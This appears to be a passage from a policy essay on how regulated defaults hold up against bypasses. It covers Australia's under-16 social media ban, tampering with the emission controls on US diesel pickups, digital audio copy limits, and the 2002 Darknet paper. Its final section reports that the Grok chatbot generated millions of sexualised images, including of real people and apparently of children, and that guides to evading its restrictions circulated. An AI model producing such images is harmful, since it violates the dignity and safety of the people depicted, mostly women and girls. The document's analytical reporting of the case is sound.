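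Children getting around the age checks explains very little of what happened in Australia. Of the children who still had an account, 50.2% said the platform had not asked them to prove their age, according to Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center's *Australia's Age Ban, Three Months In*, whose authors helped design the evaluation. About 37% had an account that listed them as 16 or over, and 18% said the platform had wrongly estimated their age as above 16. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) attributes most of the shortfall to the platforms' poor use of age checks and notes that children had little need for workarounds. The third premise, that a rule can make leading firms change the default, failed first.

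The evaluation is also weak evidence about displacement, because most children could still open TikTok and so had no reason to look for a substitute. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports that nearly 22% of children were using Pinterest and that eSafety saw early signs of a shift to it, but no significant change in children's use of AI chatbots. Daily Excelsior's *Social media giants are not complying with under-16s social media ban* reports that downloads of smaller apps such as RedNote, Yope and Lemon8 jumped after December. If the platforms start enforcing the limit properly, displacement could increase, and these first results would be a poor guide to by how much.

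The Australian government defended the limits by likening them to the minimum drinking age (iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026)), which teenagers also evade. The comparison fits the children better than the platforms, because a bar that never asked half of its young customers for identification would soon lose its licence, whereas eSafety was still investigating the largest platforms when it published the evaluation. The Age Verification Providers Association, whose members sell age checks, wants compulsory independent audits and says that platforms might prefer paying fines to making the law work.

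Britain plans a similar limit for spring 2027. Ofcom has already told platforms that guessing a user's age from behaviour, which some now rely on, will not be good enough. In July 2026 it opened an investigation into TikTok's use of this method.

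## Diesel pickups with their emission controls removed

Every company that sells new diesel pickups in the United States must meet the same pollution limits, so buyers can't avoid emission controls by choosing another brand. By contrast, when pornography sites in some American states began checking ages, many visitors moved to sites that didn't. Pickup owners who don't want the controls have to alter their trucks or drive old ones, and hundreds of thousands have altered theirs.

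The Clean Air Act makes manufacturers responsible for compliance at the point of sale. Under Title 42 of the U.S. Code, nobody may sell or import a new vehicle or engine without a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency tests the vehicles or requires someone else to test them, and a certificate lasts at most a year. To get one, makers of diesel pickups install soot filters, catalysts for nitrogen oxides (NOx, gases that help form smog), and software that runs the equipment and warns the driver of faults.

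New vehicles became much cleaner as a result. Cars, pickups and heavy trucks are now roughly 99% cleaner than 1970 models, according to EPA's *Accomplishments and Successes of Reducing Air Pollution from Transportation*. A modern diesel pickup emits about 0.2 grams of NOx per mile, a fiftieth of what was standard in the 1980s, though standard horsepower has more than doubled. That makes *k*, the cut in harm per use, about 0.98. But the rule does nothing about trucks already on the road. Of the 5.8 million larger diesel pickups registered in 2016, about 2 million dated from before 2003 and probably had none of this equipment.

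### EPA's count of altered trucks

In November 2020 EPA's enforcement staff sent its study *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) to state air agencies. It seems to have been the first attempt anywhere to measure tampering with emission controls, according to DieselNet's *US EPA confirms widespread emission tampering in diesel pickups* (2020). Tampering is hard to measure because owners don't report it and some sellers keep poor records on purpose. EPA had an unusual source, the sales records its investigators had collected over about five years of civil cases against companies selling products that defeat the controls.

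The study covered pickups rated at 8,500 to 14,000 pounds fully loaded, and only products meant to remove or disable the controls completely. EPA counted each sale as one altered truck, because sellers generally lock a product to a single vehicle. It used the manufacturer's sales figures when it had them. When it had only a distributor's figures, it estimated whether that distributor accounted for 25%, 50% or 75% of the product's sales and scaled up. For example, if a distributor had sold 1,000 units and seemed to account for half of a product's sales, EPA would count 2,000 trucks.

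By this method, EPA estimated that owners removed the controls from 557,478 trucks between 2009 and 2019, about 15% of those that had left the factory with them. It estimated the extra pollution by multiplying the number of trucks by the miles each had left to run and by the difference in emissions per mile with and without the controls. About half of the trucks were no more than three years old when altered, so most of their mileage was still ahead. EPA put the excess at 570,423 tons of NOx and about 5,400 tons of soot and other particles over the trucks' remaining lives. It compared the extra NOx to adding more than 9 million compliant pickups to the road.

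EPA says this figure is not an estimate of tampering nationwide. The agency had no sales data for 12 of the 57 product lines it knew about, and it left out all other kinds of vehicles and partial alterations, which are common. Evan Belser, who helped run the agency's air enforcement, called the result "the floor" in The Day's *550,000 pickups are cheating on diesel emissions*.

Other features of the method make the 15% estimate less reliable as a minimum. Confirmed sales account for only 352,109 trucks, or 9% of the fleet, and EPA added the rest, more than a third of its total, by scaling up. The 15% also compares trucks altered up to 2019 with trucks registered in 2016, which leaves out three years of new sales. The emission rates are based on tests of three trucks, according to The Day. For models without test results, EPA assumed that an altered truck polluted as much as an older model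 certified without the equipment, an assumption it considers conservative. Outsiders can't check the sales data because EPA withheld them to protect open cases and business secrets. The 15% figure is probably about right for these pickups, but it would be a bad guide to diesel vehicles in general, since EPA chose this class partly because tampering seemed especially common in it.

### What 15% of the trucks add

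If the 557,478 trucks with their emission controls removed are 14.7% of the fleet, the fleet is about 3.8 million trucks, which matches the registrations. EPA puts the equivalent number of compliant trucks at 9.7 million, or 257% of that fleet. Removing the controls from about 15% of trucks therefore appears to have more than tripled the fleet's pollution.

That reading is too strong, because EPA compared each altered truck with a compliant truck of its own generation. Intact trucks of the newest generation are so clean that one altered truck pollutes as much as about 34 of them. Trucks of this generation make up 37% of the altered trucks but account for 71% of the 9.7 million. An intact truck from 2003 to 2006 emits about 17 times as much NOx over its life as an intact truck of the newest generation, and the real fleet contained many older trucks.

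Working in tons avoids the problem. EPA's tables imply that the altered trucks would have emitted about 123,000 tons over their lives if their owners had left them alone. With the extra 570,000 tons they emit 5.6 times as much. If the rest of the fleet had the same mix of models, the whole fleet would have emitted about 834,000 tons with its controls intact, and tampering raised that by 68%. If the fleet had a larger share of old trucks than the altered group did, which is likely, the rise was smaller. (EPA's wording suggests that the 9.7 million includes what the altered trucks would have emitted anyway. But its figure for the oldest group is lower than the number of trucks in it, which makes sense only if EPA counted the excess alone. The difference is about 6%.)

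Without the rule every truck would have polluted freely, so if the owners who altered their trucks drive about as far as the others, *w*, the share of the original harm done by those who kept the controls, is 85%. The value of *k* depends on how much dirtier an altered truck is than an intact one:

| Altered truck's NOx, relative to the same truck intact | Share of NOx averted (*k* × *w*) | Rise in the fleet's NOx due to tampering | Altered trucks' share of the fleet's NOx |
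|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 times (tons over the trucks' lives) | 70% | 68% | 49% |
| 18.4 times (from EPA's 9.7 million trucks) | 81% | 257% | 76% |
| 50 times (a modern truck altered when new) | 84% | about 720% | 90% |

*All rows assume that owners have altered 14.7% of the trucks, and that a truck without controls pollutes as much as an altered one.*

The first row best describes the fleet EPA studied, though it is somewhat low because its ratio includes the clean miles trucks drove before their owners altered them. The fleet should move towards the lower rows as old trucks are scrapped and the intact ones become cleaner on average.

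In every row, the default prevents most of the pollution the trucks would otherwise have caused, and a small minority of owners causes about half or more of what is left. Unlike spammers or phone thieves, the owners who remove the controls were no more harmful than anyone else before the rule. They now cause a large share of the pollution because everyone else's trucks became so clean. Reducing the number of altered trucks would now achieve much more than a stricter limit on new ones. At a 15% bypass rate, raising *k* from 0.98 to 0.99 prevents less than one more percentage point of the original pollution, while cutting the bypass rate to 10% prevents about five.

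### A bypass bought online

Few pickup owners could have worked out how to defeat their trucks' emission controls. They bought products from people who had, much as people with no technical skill relied on others' tools to copy music. The products used on the 557,478 trucks came from just 28 manufacturers, an average of about 20,000 trucks each. Many retailers sold online nationwide, and EPA found invoices for such products in all 50 states and about 83% of counties.

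EPA lists more power, better fuel economy and avoiding the cost and time of maintaining the controls as reasons owners wanted these products. Professional drivers complain especially loudly about the controls. Land Line's *EPA doubles down on DEF overhaul, demands data from manufacturers* reports that Lewie Pugh, of a truckers' association that opposes the rules, told an EPA hearing in 2022 that he had repeatedly replaced the whole filter system on his 2012 truck at $6,000 a time. His truck was heavier than those in the study, but the incentive is the same. An iPhone's anti-theft lock protects the phone's owner, whereas a truck's filter protects people who breathe the air behind the truck, and the truck's owner pays for repairs. It is a little surprising that as many as 85% of owners kept the controls. The law or the price presumably put some off, and some had probably never heard of the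 products.

The bypass rate also varied widely by state. EPA estimated that owners had altered 25.6% of the trucks in North Dakota and 24.4% in Idaho, but only 2.7% in California. It based these estimates on where the buyers on about 150,000 invoices lived, so they may miss sellers who were popular in one region. The trucks and websites were much the same everywhere, so something else must account for the gap, but EPA doesn't explain it. California has its own strict vehicle programme, and federal enforcement concentrates on manufacturers and sellers, leaving states to discourage buyers. If state enforcement is the reason, and every state could match California, then with *k* at 0.98 the default would avert about 95% of the pollution.

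### From truck makers to sellers

Congress has repeatedly widened the ban on tampering. In 1970 it forbade makers and dealers to disable the controls on a truck they had already sold. In 1977 it added repair businesses and companies that run fleets. In 1990 it extended the ban to any person, including an owner working on his own truck, and forbade anyone to make, sell or install parts whose main effect is to defeat the controls.

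But the largest cases were against manufacturers. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges over software it used to cheat on emission tests, and paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil settlements, according to CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating*. Cummins, which makes the engines in some Ram pickups, later agreed to a record civil penalty under the Clean Air Act. EPA alleged that more than 630,000 of those trucks, from model years 2013 to 2019, left the factory with illegal software that made their emission controls less effective on the road than in the test. EPA required Cummins to repair at least 85% of them within three years.

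That is more trucks than owners had altered in a decade. The factory software weakened the controls without removing them, so each truck probably did less damage than an altered one. But EPA's study treated intact trucks as if they met their certified limits. If hundreds of thousands didn't, the default controls were preventing less pollution than the table suggests, and altered trucks accounted for a smaller share of the pollution that remained. Discovering the fault took outside testing, because owners can't see NOx, just as Netscape users couldn't see the length of a key. Once the authorities had found it, though, they could make one company repair most of the trucks, whereas they would have to find each truck that an owner had altered.

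Taking action against the sellers is a compromise between the two. After President Trump first took office in 2017, EPA began investigating companies that sold these products, and by the time of the 2020 study it had resolved more than 70 civil cases involving over a million products. It then made the sellers a national priority for fiscal years 2020 to 2023. EPA's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative* reports 172 civil cases in that period, with $55.5 million in penalties, and 17 criminal cases that led to a total of 54 months in prison. The agency also filed a complaint against eBay.

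The reasoning resembles the argument for regulating leading firms, since a few dozen companies supplied most of the known products and hundreds of thousands of drivers used them. But a truck maker has factories and a brand to protect and needs a new certificate every year, while a small online seller may have little to lose. Civil penalties averaged about $320,000 a case. EPA hasn't published a count of altered trucks since its 2020 study, so nobody knows whether the campaign reduced tampering.

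### Enforcement since 2025

The second Trump administration has reversed much of this. In November 2025 the president pardoned Troy Lake, a Wyoming mechanic who had served seven months in prison for disabling controls on diesel trucks. In January 2026 the Justice Department told prosecutors to drop criminal cases over the sale of these products, and EPA told its staff to stop criminal investigations of tampering with the software. According to CBS News, the department adopted a defendant's argument on appeal that the Act makes such tampering a civil offence but not a crime. EPA's career lawyers disagreed. The department's order could affect more than a dozen pending prosecutions and more than 20 investigations. In March a court ended the probation of a large seller, Rudy's Performance Parts, and cancelled its unpaid criminal fines, according to its lawyers at Sidley (2026). In July the president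 pardoned nine more people in Clean Air Act cases, days after telling EPA in a memo that Americans could fix their own vehicles as they saw fit, according to Fortune (2026).

The change is modest on paper. Criminal cases were only about 9% of those EPA finished during its campaign, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026). Selling the products remains illegal, civil penalties still apply, many states have their own bans, and a later administration could prosecute violations up to five years old. But the threat of prison may have deterred sellers who could treat a fine as a business cost, and the pardons suggest to them that the government sympathises. The article also reports staff cuts at the Justice Department and fewer civil cases from EPA, though it describes these as too recent to show a trend.

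The catalysts in newer diesels need a liquid called diesel exhaust fluid, and makers have programmed the engines to lose power if the fluid runs out or the system fails. Drivers complain that faulty sensors can strand them. In August 2025 EPA urged makers to soften the power cuts on existing trucks, and in July 2026 it proposed to abolish them and to relax other parts of a rule for heavy trucks from model year 2027 (Wolfe, 2026, *EPA finally unveils relaxed NOx rule*). Truck operators were still waiting for the final version in mid-November (Clark, 2026, *What fleets need to know about EPA’s proposed 2027 NOx rule changes*).

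Environmental groups argue in NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026) that the power cuts are the main thing making owners keep their emission controls working. They estimate that NOx from all heavy vehicles between 2027 and 2055 would rise by as much as 38% if 2% of them ran without the fluid, and by as much as 372% if 20% did. These are opponents' figures, and the 2% and 20% are assumptions, since nobody knows how many drivers would stop buying the fluid. But they imply that a truck without it emits up to about 20 times as much NOx as the average, close to the middle row of the table. Even in their worst case, the formula gives 76% of the original pollution averted, although these vehicles would emit nearly five times as much NOx as they would with every system working.

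The proposal leaves the numerical limit alone, so new trucks would still come with catalysts and filters. But drivers who let the fluid run out would no longer lose power and wouldn't need to buy a bypass. Senator Cynthia Lummis, who pressed for Lake's pardon, wants to go further. Her Diesel Truck Liberation Act, described in Jalopnik's *Trump Pardons Diesel Tuner Convicted Of Violating The Clean Air Act*, would bar the government from enforcing the rules on installing the controls. Makers could then decide whether to keep fitting equipment that many of their customers dislike and that mostly benefits other people.

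## Copy limits in digital audio recorders and the move to MP3

The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 required every digital audio recorder sold to American consumers to limit copying, and it still does. The Act covered its industry as fully as the Clean Air Act covers makers of new diesel trucks. But people soon found they could copy music on computers, which the Act left out, and the limit now affects almost nobody.

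### The copy limit

A cassette copy of a record sounded a little worse than the record, and a copy of the cassette sounded worse still. Digital copies hardly deteriorate, so a single disc could be the source of thousands of good ones. The Act addressed this with the Serial Copy Management System, which uses codes that accompany the music and indicate whether it is copyrighted and whether it is an original or a copy. A recorder with the system lets its owner copy an original any number of times, but it marks each result as a copy and will not copy anything marked that way.

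Suppose someone buys a disc and copies it for three friends, each friend makes three more copies for others, and each of those nine people does the same. The system would have stopped all but the first three of these 39 copies, but the buyer could still have made all 39 from the original disc. The cut in harm per use, *k*, could therefore be above 0.9 for copying that passes from friend to friend and zero for someone who copies only originals.

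The text of the law in Stanford's *Digital Audio Recording Devices and Media* also forbids selling a device or service whose main purpose or effect is to defeat the system. A court can award up to $2,500 for each illegal device. Makers and importers pay a royalty of 2% of the wholesale price of each recorder, with a minimum of $1 and usually a maximum of $8, and 3% of the price of blank discs and tapes. Record companies, performers, songwriters and music publishers share the money. In return, copyright owners cannot sue manufacturers for selling the recorders, or consumers for using them to copy music non-commercially. According to the U.S. Copyright Office (1993), Congress passed the Act after the interested parties reached an agreement.

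The Act exempts professional equipment, dictation machines and answering machines. Its most important limit is its definition of a recorder, which covers a machine only if the maker designed or marketed its digital recording function mainly for copying music. This excludes personal computers.

### Recorders that few Americans bought

The digital recorders the Act covered were selling poorly before Congress passed it. The Los Angeles Times (1988) predicted that the first digital tape recorders would cost $1,200 to $1,500, more than most people could afford. A music magazine in the online archive Muzines described their sales as disappointing by the end of 1990. The same article listed a Casio recorder that already had the copy limit, so the Act partly wrote into law what some makers did anyway, as California later did with phone locks.

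Two cheaper formats, Sony's MiniDisc and the Philips-backed Digital Compact Cassette, arrived around the time of the Act. Neither had been a big hit by January 1993, according to a survey of shops in the Los Angeles Times' *Consumer Indifference Hits Digital vs. MiniDisc War*. MiniDisc players cost $600 to $800 and the Philips machines $800 to $1,000. Customers were curious, but the economy was weak and even wealthy ones hesitated.

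Sales in Japan suggest that the copy limit was not what put Americans off digital recorders. Open Culture's *The Story of the MiniDisc* (2021) reports that MiniDisc machines came to outsell CD players there. Compact discs cost about twice as much in Japan as in the United States, but customers could rent a dozen albums for the price of one and copy them at home, which gave them a reason to buy a recorder. An American-style limit would have allowed this, since each copy came from an original. American buyers also faced high prices and a confusing choice of formats.

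Royalty payments roughly indicate how many products bound by the rules Americans bought later. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Financial Statement for Compulsory Licenses* records $3.7 million in royalties for 2001. The office's *Statutory Licensing Fiduciary Assets* shows nothing in fiscal 2021 and about $4,000 in fiscal 2022, all of it for 2019.

| Royalties | Wholesale sales if all came from recorders (2%) | Wholesale sales if all came from blank media (3%) |
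|---|---|---|
| $3.7 million, for 2001 | $185 million | $123 million |
| About $4,000, in fiscal 2022 | $200,000 | $133,000 |

*The sales figures are estimates from the royalty rates and ignore the minimum and maximum payments per recorder.*

Companies owed a royalty of at least $1 on every recorder, so they can't have paid for more than about 3.7 million recorders in 2001. The true number must have been lower, since some of that year's royalties came from blank media. Napster, a service for swapping music files between computers, had tens of millions of users that year. The two figures measure different things, but they leave little doubt that most copying was happening on computers. Companies also seem not to have owed royalties on blank discs marketed for computers, because the Act covers only media that people mainly buy to use in the recorders it regulates.

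The government has never ended the system. In January 2026, the Copyright Royalty Board's *2025 DART-SRF(CO) Claims* listed people applying for a share of the previous year's royalties.

### The Rio case

Before compression, music files were too big for most people to send over the internet. The most popular compression method, MP3, cut a file to about a twelfth of its size with little loss of quality, and anyone could use it free. Most MP3 files carried no codes about copyright or copying, so a recorder that checked for them would have had nothing to act on.

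In 1998 the American company Diamond Multimedia began selling the Rio, a portable player about the size of a cassette that held roughly an hour of music and cost less than $200. It received MP3 files from a computer through a cable and could not send them to other devices, though a user could move its memory card to another Rio. The Recording Industry Association of America, whose members controlled about 90% of US record distribution, sued to stop sales because the Rio had no copy limit and Diamond had paid no royalties. According to Internet Library, the trial court decided that the Audio Home Recording Act covered the Rio but refused to ban it, reasoning that royalties could make up for any harm.

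The association appealed and lost again, this time on the more important question of whether the Act covered the Rio at all. In *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc*, Judge O'Scannlain (1999) wrote for the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that the Rio was not a recorder under the Act. To count as one, a device had to copy either from a broadcast, which the Rio couldn't do, or from a "digital musical recording", meaning an object such as a disc or tape that holds only sounds and material incidental to them. The Rio copied from a computer's hard drive, which didn't qualify because it also holds programs and other data. The computer was not a recorder either, because its main purpose was to run programs.

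The trial court had worried that this reading would leave the Act with little effect, since any maker could escape it by passing music through a computer first. O'Scannlain accepted that this might be true, but wrote that the Act "seems to have been expressly designed to create this loophole". He added that the copy limit would have been pointless on the Rio, because the system's rules tell a recorder to treat music without codes as an original. A Rio that followed them would have labelled every song as one that other machines could copy freely.

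To explain the loophole, Diamond told the court that the industries had agreed to leave computers out and that the computer industry would otherwise have fought the bill. It supported this with a sworn statement from someone who had taken part in the negotiations. If that is right, Congress could pass the rule only by exempting computers, which later made it irrelevant. The exemption probably looked like a small concession in 1992, because few people listened to music on computers.

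The argument for regulating leading firms depends on most people using their products, but people stopped using digital audio recorders or never started. They moved to computers and MP3 players because these were cheaper or did more, and many already owned a computer for other reasons. Hardly anyone seems to have bought either one to avoid the copy limit, so this was different from displacement. The rule became useless because the product it covered lost to another. The default never changed, but *w*, the share of the harm done by people who stayed on it, fell towards zero.

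### Why one break can be enough

File sharing also threatened stronger locks than the one in the 1992 Act, including locks on the music itself. In 2002 four Microsoft engineers explained why. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used "darknet" to mean all the ways in which people share copies, from swapping discs to sending files over the internet. They stressed that the views were their own and not the company's. Their theory has three assumptions:

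1. Some users will always be able to get a widely sold song, film or program in a form they can copy.
2. People will copy it if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link the users to one another.

If all three assumptions hold, one person can remove the lock from a song and share it, and everyone else gets a file that plays like any other. The theory also covers the tools for breaking locks. The scrambling system on DVDs worked until somebody wrote a program to defeat it. The code then spread through websites, discussion groups and even T-shirts, although American law in principle made it a crime to develop such a program. Biddle and colleagues called such a system weak to "break once, break everywhere". In a strong system, what someone learns by breaking one copy doesn't help them break the next.

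A ready-made bypass is so effective because it also works for people who could not defeat the lock themselves. Suppose a million people buy a locked product and 1% of them have the skill to defeat the lock. If each has to do it alone, at most 10,000 get past it. If one of them shares a bypass and 30% of buyers use it, 300,000 do. Only the second number depends on how easy the bypass is to find and use. The same reasoning applies to the kits sold to diesel owners and to modified AI models shared online, though each kit costs money to make and a file costs almost nothing to copy.

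### When a lock still holds

Biddle and colleagues said that even a weak lock is highly effective when people share only within small, isolated groups, though the theory is often repeated as if it showed that protection never works. If one person in 10,000 can break a lock and people share only within separate circles of 50, about one circle in 200 will include someone who can, and the other 199 will get no unlocked copy. If the circles overlap, the unlocked copy can spread from one to the next until it reaches nearly everybody.

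Before the mid-1990s, people copied tapes and floppy disks mostly among friends. A copy could take days or weeks to arrive, and nobody could search everyone else's collection. Napster greatly improved on this with a central index of what all its users had, but the index was also the only part a court could act against. After judges ordered Napster to block copyrighted songs, users found less and left. Biddle and colleagues concluded that lawsuits were the most effective way to fight file sharing, and that the search system was the best target for them.

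Gnutella, which came next, had no central index and no company running it. It was still fairly centralized in practice, because most users downloaded without sharing and a tiny fraction of computers supplied most of the files. Those computers had fast connections, often at universities and companies, and their addresses were publicly visible. The harm from copying was broad because a great many ordinary people downloaded songs, but there were few enough suppliers for copyright owners to threaten them one at a time. Biddle and colleagues expected these threats to work only until home connections became fast enough to replace the universities'.

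The theory's assumptions were also weaker for some products than for others. In 2002 film files were so large that only very determined or price-conscious people would download one instead of renting it for a few dollars. Companies mostly wanted to obey the law and policed their own networks. Satellite broadcasters could change their keys every few seconds, so a stolen key was useful only if it reached other viewers almost at once. The theory never applied to secrets held by only a few people.

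Congress could have tried to close the loophole by requiring every device that plays music or films to look for a hidden mark and refuse unauthorized copies. Senator Fritz Hollings proposed a bill along these lines, but it did not become law. Biddle and colleagues thought such a law would not work. On a computer, a user could replace the software that looked for the mark. Putting the detector in hardware would mean placing a secret key in millions of machines, and once someone extracted the key, owners would have to replace equipment they expected to use for years. They also pointed out that a player with the detector is less useful than one without it, so no company would include one voluntarily.

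### Software written to avoid a law

Lessig saw software as a way for governments to regulate people. In *When Code Isn't Law* (2003), the law professor Tim Wu pointed out that programmers can also use it to escape regulation. People who find a law burdensome can try to change it, usually by lobbying or going to court, or they can avoid it. Changing a law takes organisation and benefits even those who didn't help, whereas avoiding it takes no organisation and benefits only those who do it. File sharing therefore suited young music listeners, who had computers but no lobby. Wu compared the programmer to a tax lawyer who finds the gap between a law's purpose and what it can reach.

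Copyright had two gaps of this kind. First, it relied on gatekeepers, the few businesses able to distribute music on a large scale. File-sharing programs bypassed them, which left copyright owners to pursue millions of individual users. Second, most people saw nothing wrong with copying music at home. Wu thought the programs exploited this by making a download feel more like taping a friend's record than stealing from a shop.

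Wu also noticed that the people avoiding the law needed others to obey it, because artists cannot go on making music unless someone pays for it. In 2003 the less computer-minded majority was still paying. He doubted that many other laws were as easy to avoid as copyright, and the other cases partly support him. File sharing removed the supplier that a regulator would normally pursue, while diesel kits still need a manufacturer and sites without age checks still have owners.

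### Convenience and restriction

Biddle and colleagues argued that a locked song is worth less to a buyer than the same song unlocked, so stronger protection can drive customers towards illegal copies. They advised music companies competing with free copies to make their own products cheap and easy to use, and said these companies would probably earn more by selling songs unlocked.

The industry was slow to follow the advice. American revenue from recorded music fell by about half in the fifteen years after 1999, then recovered. File sharing probably caused much of the decline, though how much is disputed. O'Scannlain had already noted the critics' point that people who take a song for free often would not have paid for it. Legal downloads also cut revenue because listeners could buy one song instead of a whole album. Apple opened its music shop in 2003, selling songs for 99 cents with a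 lock that limited how people could use them. By 2009 it had dropped the lock, which is consistent with the engineers' argument.

But the engineers' argument fits streaming less well. Most listeners now stream music from services such as Spotify, where a subscriber cannot copy a song to another program or keep it after cancelling. The 1992 recorders were much less restrictive, letting people make as many copies of an original as they liked and keep them for ever. Hardly anyone minds the tighter limits, because a streaming service has nearly every song and starts playing it at once. The engineers were comparing a locked file with the same file unlocked, but a streaming subscriber gets a different product and has little use for a file.

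Americans passed over an expensive recorder with mild restrictions but later accepted a cheap service with heavy ones. The strictness of a default seems to matter less than whether it stops people from doing something they want to do. Neither the copy limit nor the locks got listeners to pay again. The companies that succeeded had to offer something more convenient than the free alternative.

Free file sharing was also becoming less convenient. Copyright owners had closed Napster and were suing people who shared large collections, so listeners in the mid-2000s were comparing Apple's shop with services that might disappear or get them sued. Because the lawsuits and the licensed services arrived in the same years, revenue figures can't show how much of the return to paid music was due to better products and how much to legal pressure.

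## Sexualised images from Grok and from open image models

Music listeners ignored the regulated recorders because computers did more, but many people did not seek out less restricted tools to make sexual images of real people with AI. Such images were already available from small websites, and people could make them on their own computers with open-weight models. Their numbers jumped at the turn of 2026, when Grok, a chatbot built into a large social network, began making them on request. The jump gives a rough idea of how much a leading product's default can hold back even when alternatives are easy to find.

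Researchers call this material non-consensual intimate imagery, and use the term "nudification tools" for software that alters photographs to undress people. The targets are overwhelmingly women and girls.

### Tools that already existed

Making a convincing sexualised fake used to take skill. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) reviews research from that period, when a small number of people made most of the material and mainly targeted famous women. MrDeepFakes, one of the largest forums for this material, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). The forum closed in May 2025.

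By then open image models had removed most of the need for skill. Hobbyists publish small add-on files that adapt a model to reproduce a particular person's likeness. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found 34,439 of these variants that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models. These were downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. The researchers also examined about 2,000 variants more closely, on Civitai and another site, and found that 96% depicted women.

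These files are ready-made bypasses. Only 2,804 people had uploaded any of the variants on Civitai, and one had uploaded 975, but each file had been downloaded an average of 433 times. The download total doesn't measure how many people downloaded the files or how many images they made. Some users may have wanted only harmless pictures of a film star. About 15% of the variants were tagged "sexy" and fewer than 1% had an explicit tag, but Civitai forbids sexual depictions of real people, which gives uploaders a reason to leave such tags off. Hawkins and colleagues concluded that the sites' statistics can't be used to count intimate images, because the models run on private computers.

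Nudification websites are even easier to use. Cui and colleagues cite an audit of 20 sites that sold the service, which found that users needed virtually no technical skill. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), schools have reported pupils using nudification apps to make pornographic images of classmates.

### What changed on X

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. Grok has a public account on X, and when a user asked it to alter a picture, it posted the result publicly. In July 2025 xAI released a "spicy" mode that removed some protections against adult content, according to Open Terms Archive's *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK*. Companies that keep their models closed usually filter such material, but no law specific to AI required them to, and xAI could drop the default on its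 own.

X added a button that let users edit any image on the site just before Christmas, according to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*, or on 29 December, according to The Independent. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests multiplied. Conger and colleagues found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds between then and 8 January, about fourteen times the 311,762 it posted in the previous nine days.

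If the button did arrive before Christmas, users had it for most of the quieter nine days, so the button alone can't explain the rise. Musk's posts publicised it, and every altered picture showed other users what Grok would do. Downloadable models and nudification sites had been available for years without anything comparable happening on X. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), told the Times that earlier tools lacked Grok's distribution, ease of use and place inside a large platform. All three changed at once, so we can't tell from this episode which mattered most.

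### The estimate of three million

CCDH, a British nonprofit, produced the best-known figure. It used AI to help sort a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 images in the sample, or 65%, were sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million. The sample also contained 101 images that appeared to show children, which scales up to 23,338.

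Chance barely affects the larger number, because the sample was so big, but it matters more for the smaller one. A different random sample could easily have contained 80 such images or 120, which would have made the estimate about 18,000 or 28,000. The age judgments are also based on appearance.

CCDH's definition is a bigger problem. It counted an image as sexualised if, for example, it showed a person in a sexual position or in revealing clothing, including swimwear, whether or not the person was real or had consented. Musk's bikini picture would count, as would similar pictures that users made of themselves as a joke. Three million is therefore an estimate of all sexualised pictures, and the number of non-consensual ones must be lower.

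Two other counts suggest that the sorting was sound. The Times used one AI model to find women in a sample of 525,000 Grok images and another to judge whether the images were sexual, and its reporters checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of Grok's images were sexualised images of women, or at least 1.8 million in nine days. For *Grok Unleashed*, a report by the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud studied 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January. People in minimal clothing appeared in 53% of them, and 81% of those people looked like women, which works out at about 43% of all the images. CCDH's estimate for women was almost 2 million, also a little over 40%. Much of the gap between the Times's figure and the three million comes from pictures of men, which the Times did not count.

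Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over earlier research on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. The dispute is one reason it matters that two independent counts agree with CCDH's.

### Limits and investigations

X and xAI did not answer the Times's questions about the images. According to TechSpot, an X spokesperson had said earlier that the company removed illegal content and permanently suspended accounts, and that anyone "prompting Grok to make illegal content" would be treated like someone who uploaded it. That put the responsibility on users, although the company had decided which requests its chatbot would fulfil.

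On 8 or 9 January (reports differ), X restricted image generation to paying subscribers. The vast majority of users lost the feature (Fortune, 2026), and the number of images fell significantly. Subscribers had given the company their card details, so it could in theory identify those who misused the tool. On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers (Storyboard18). It also promised to report to the police any accounts seeking sexualised material of minors (The Decoder).

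By then Indonesia had become the first country to block Grok, Ofcom had opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general had announced one a few hours before the second set of limits. Reuters' *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* (2026) treated the change as a rare win for regulators. The change took two weeks, whereas Ofcom needs months for each small pornography site. But no regulator had yet ruled against X, which gave way to public pressure and the threat of a penalty, much as phone makers had when officials campaigned for a kill switch.

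The new limits also covered less than the announcement suggested. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's public account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of other close-fitting outfits. The limits did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. On X, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on 15 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, while guides to getting round its restrictions circulated openly (Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026)). SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, put Grok's legal risks at more than €460 million in its stock-market listing documents.

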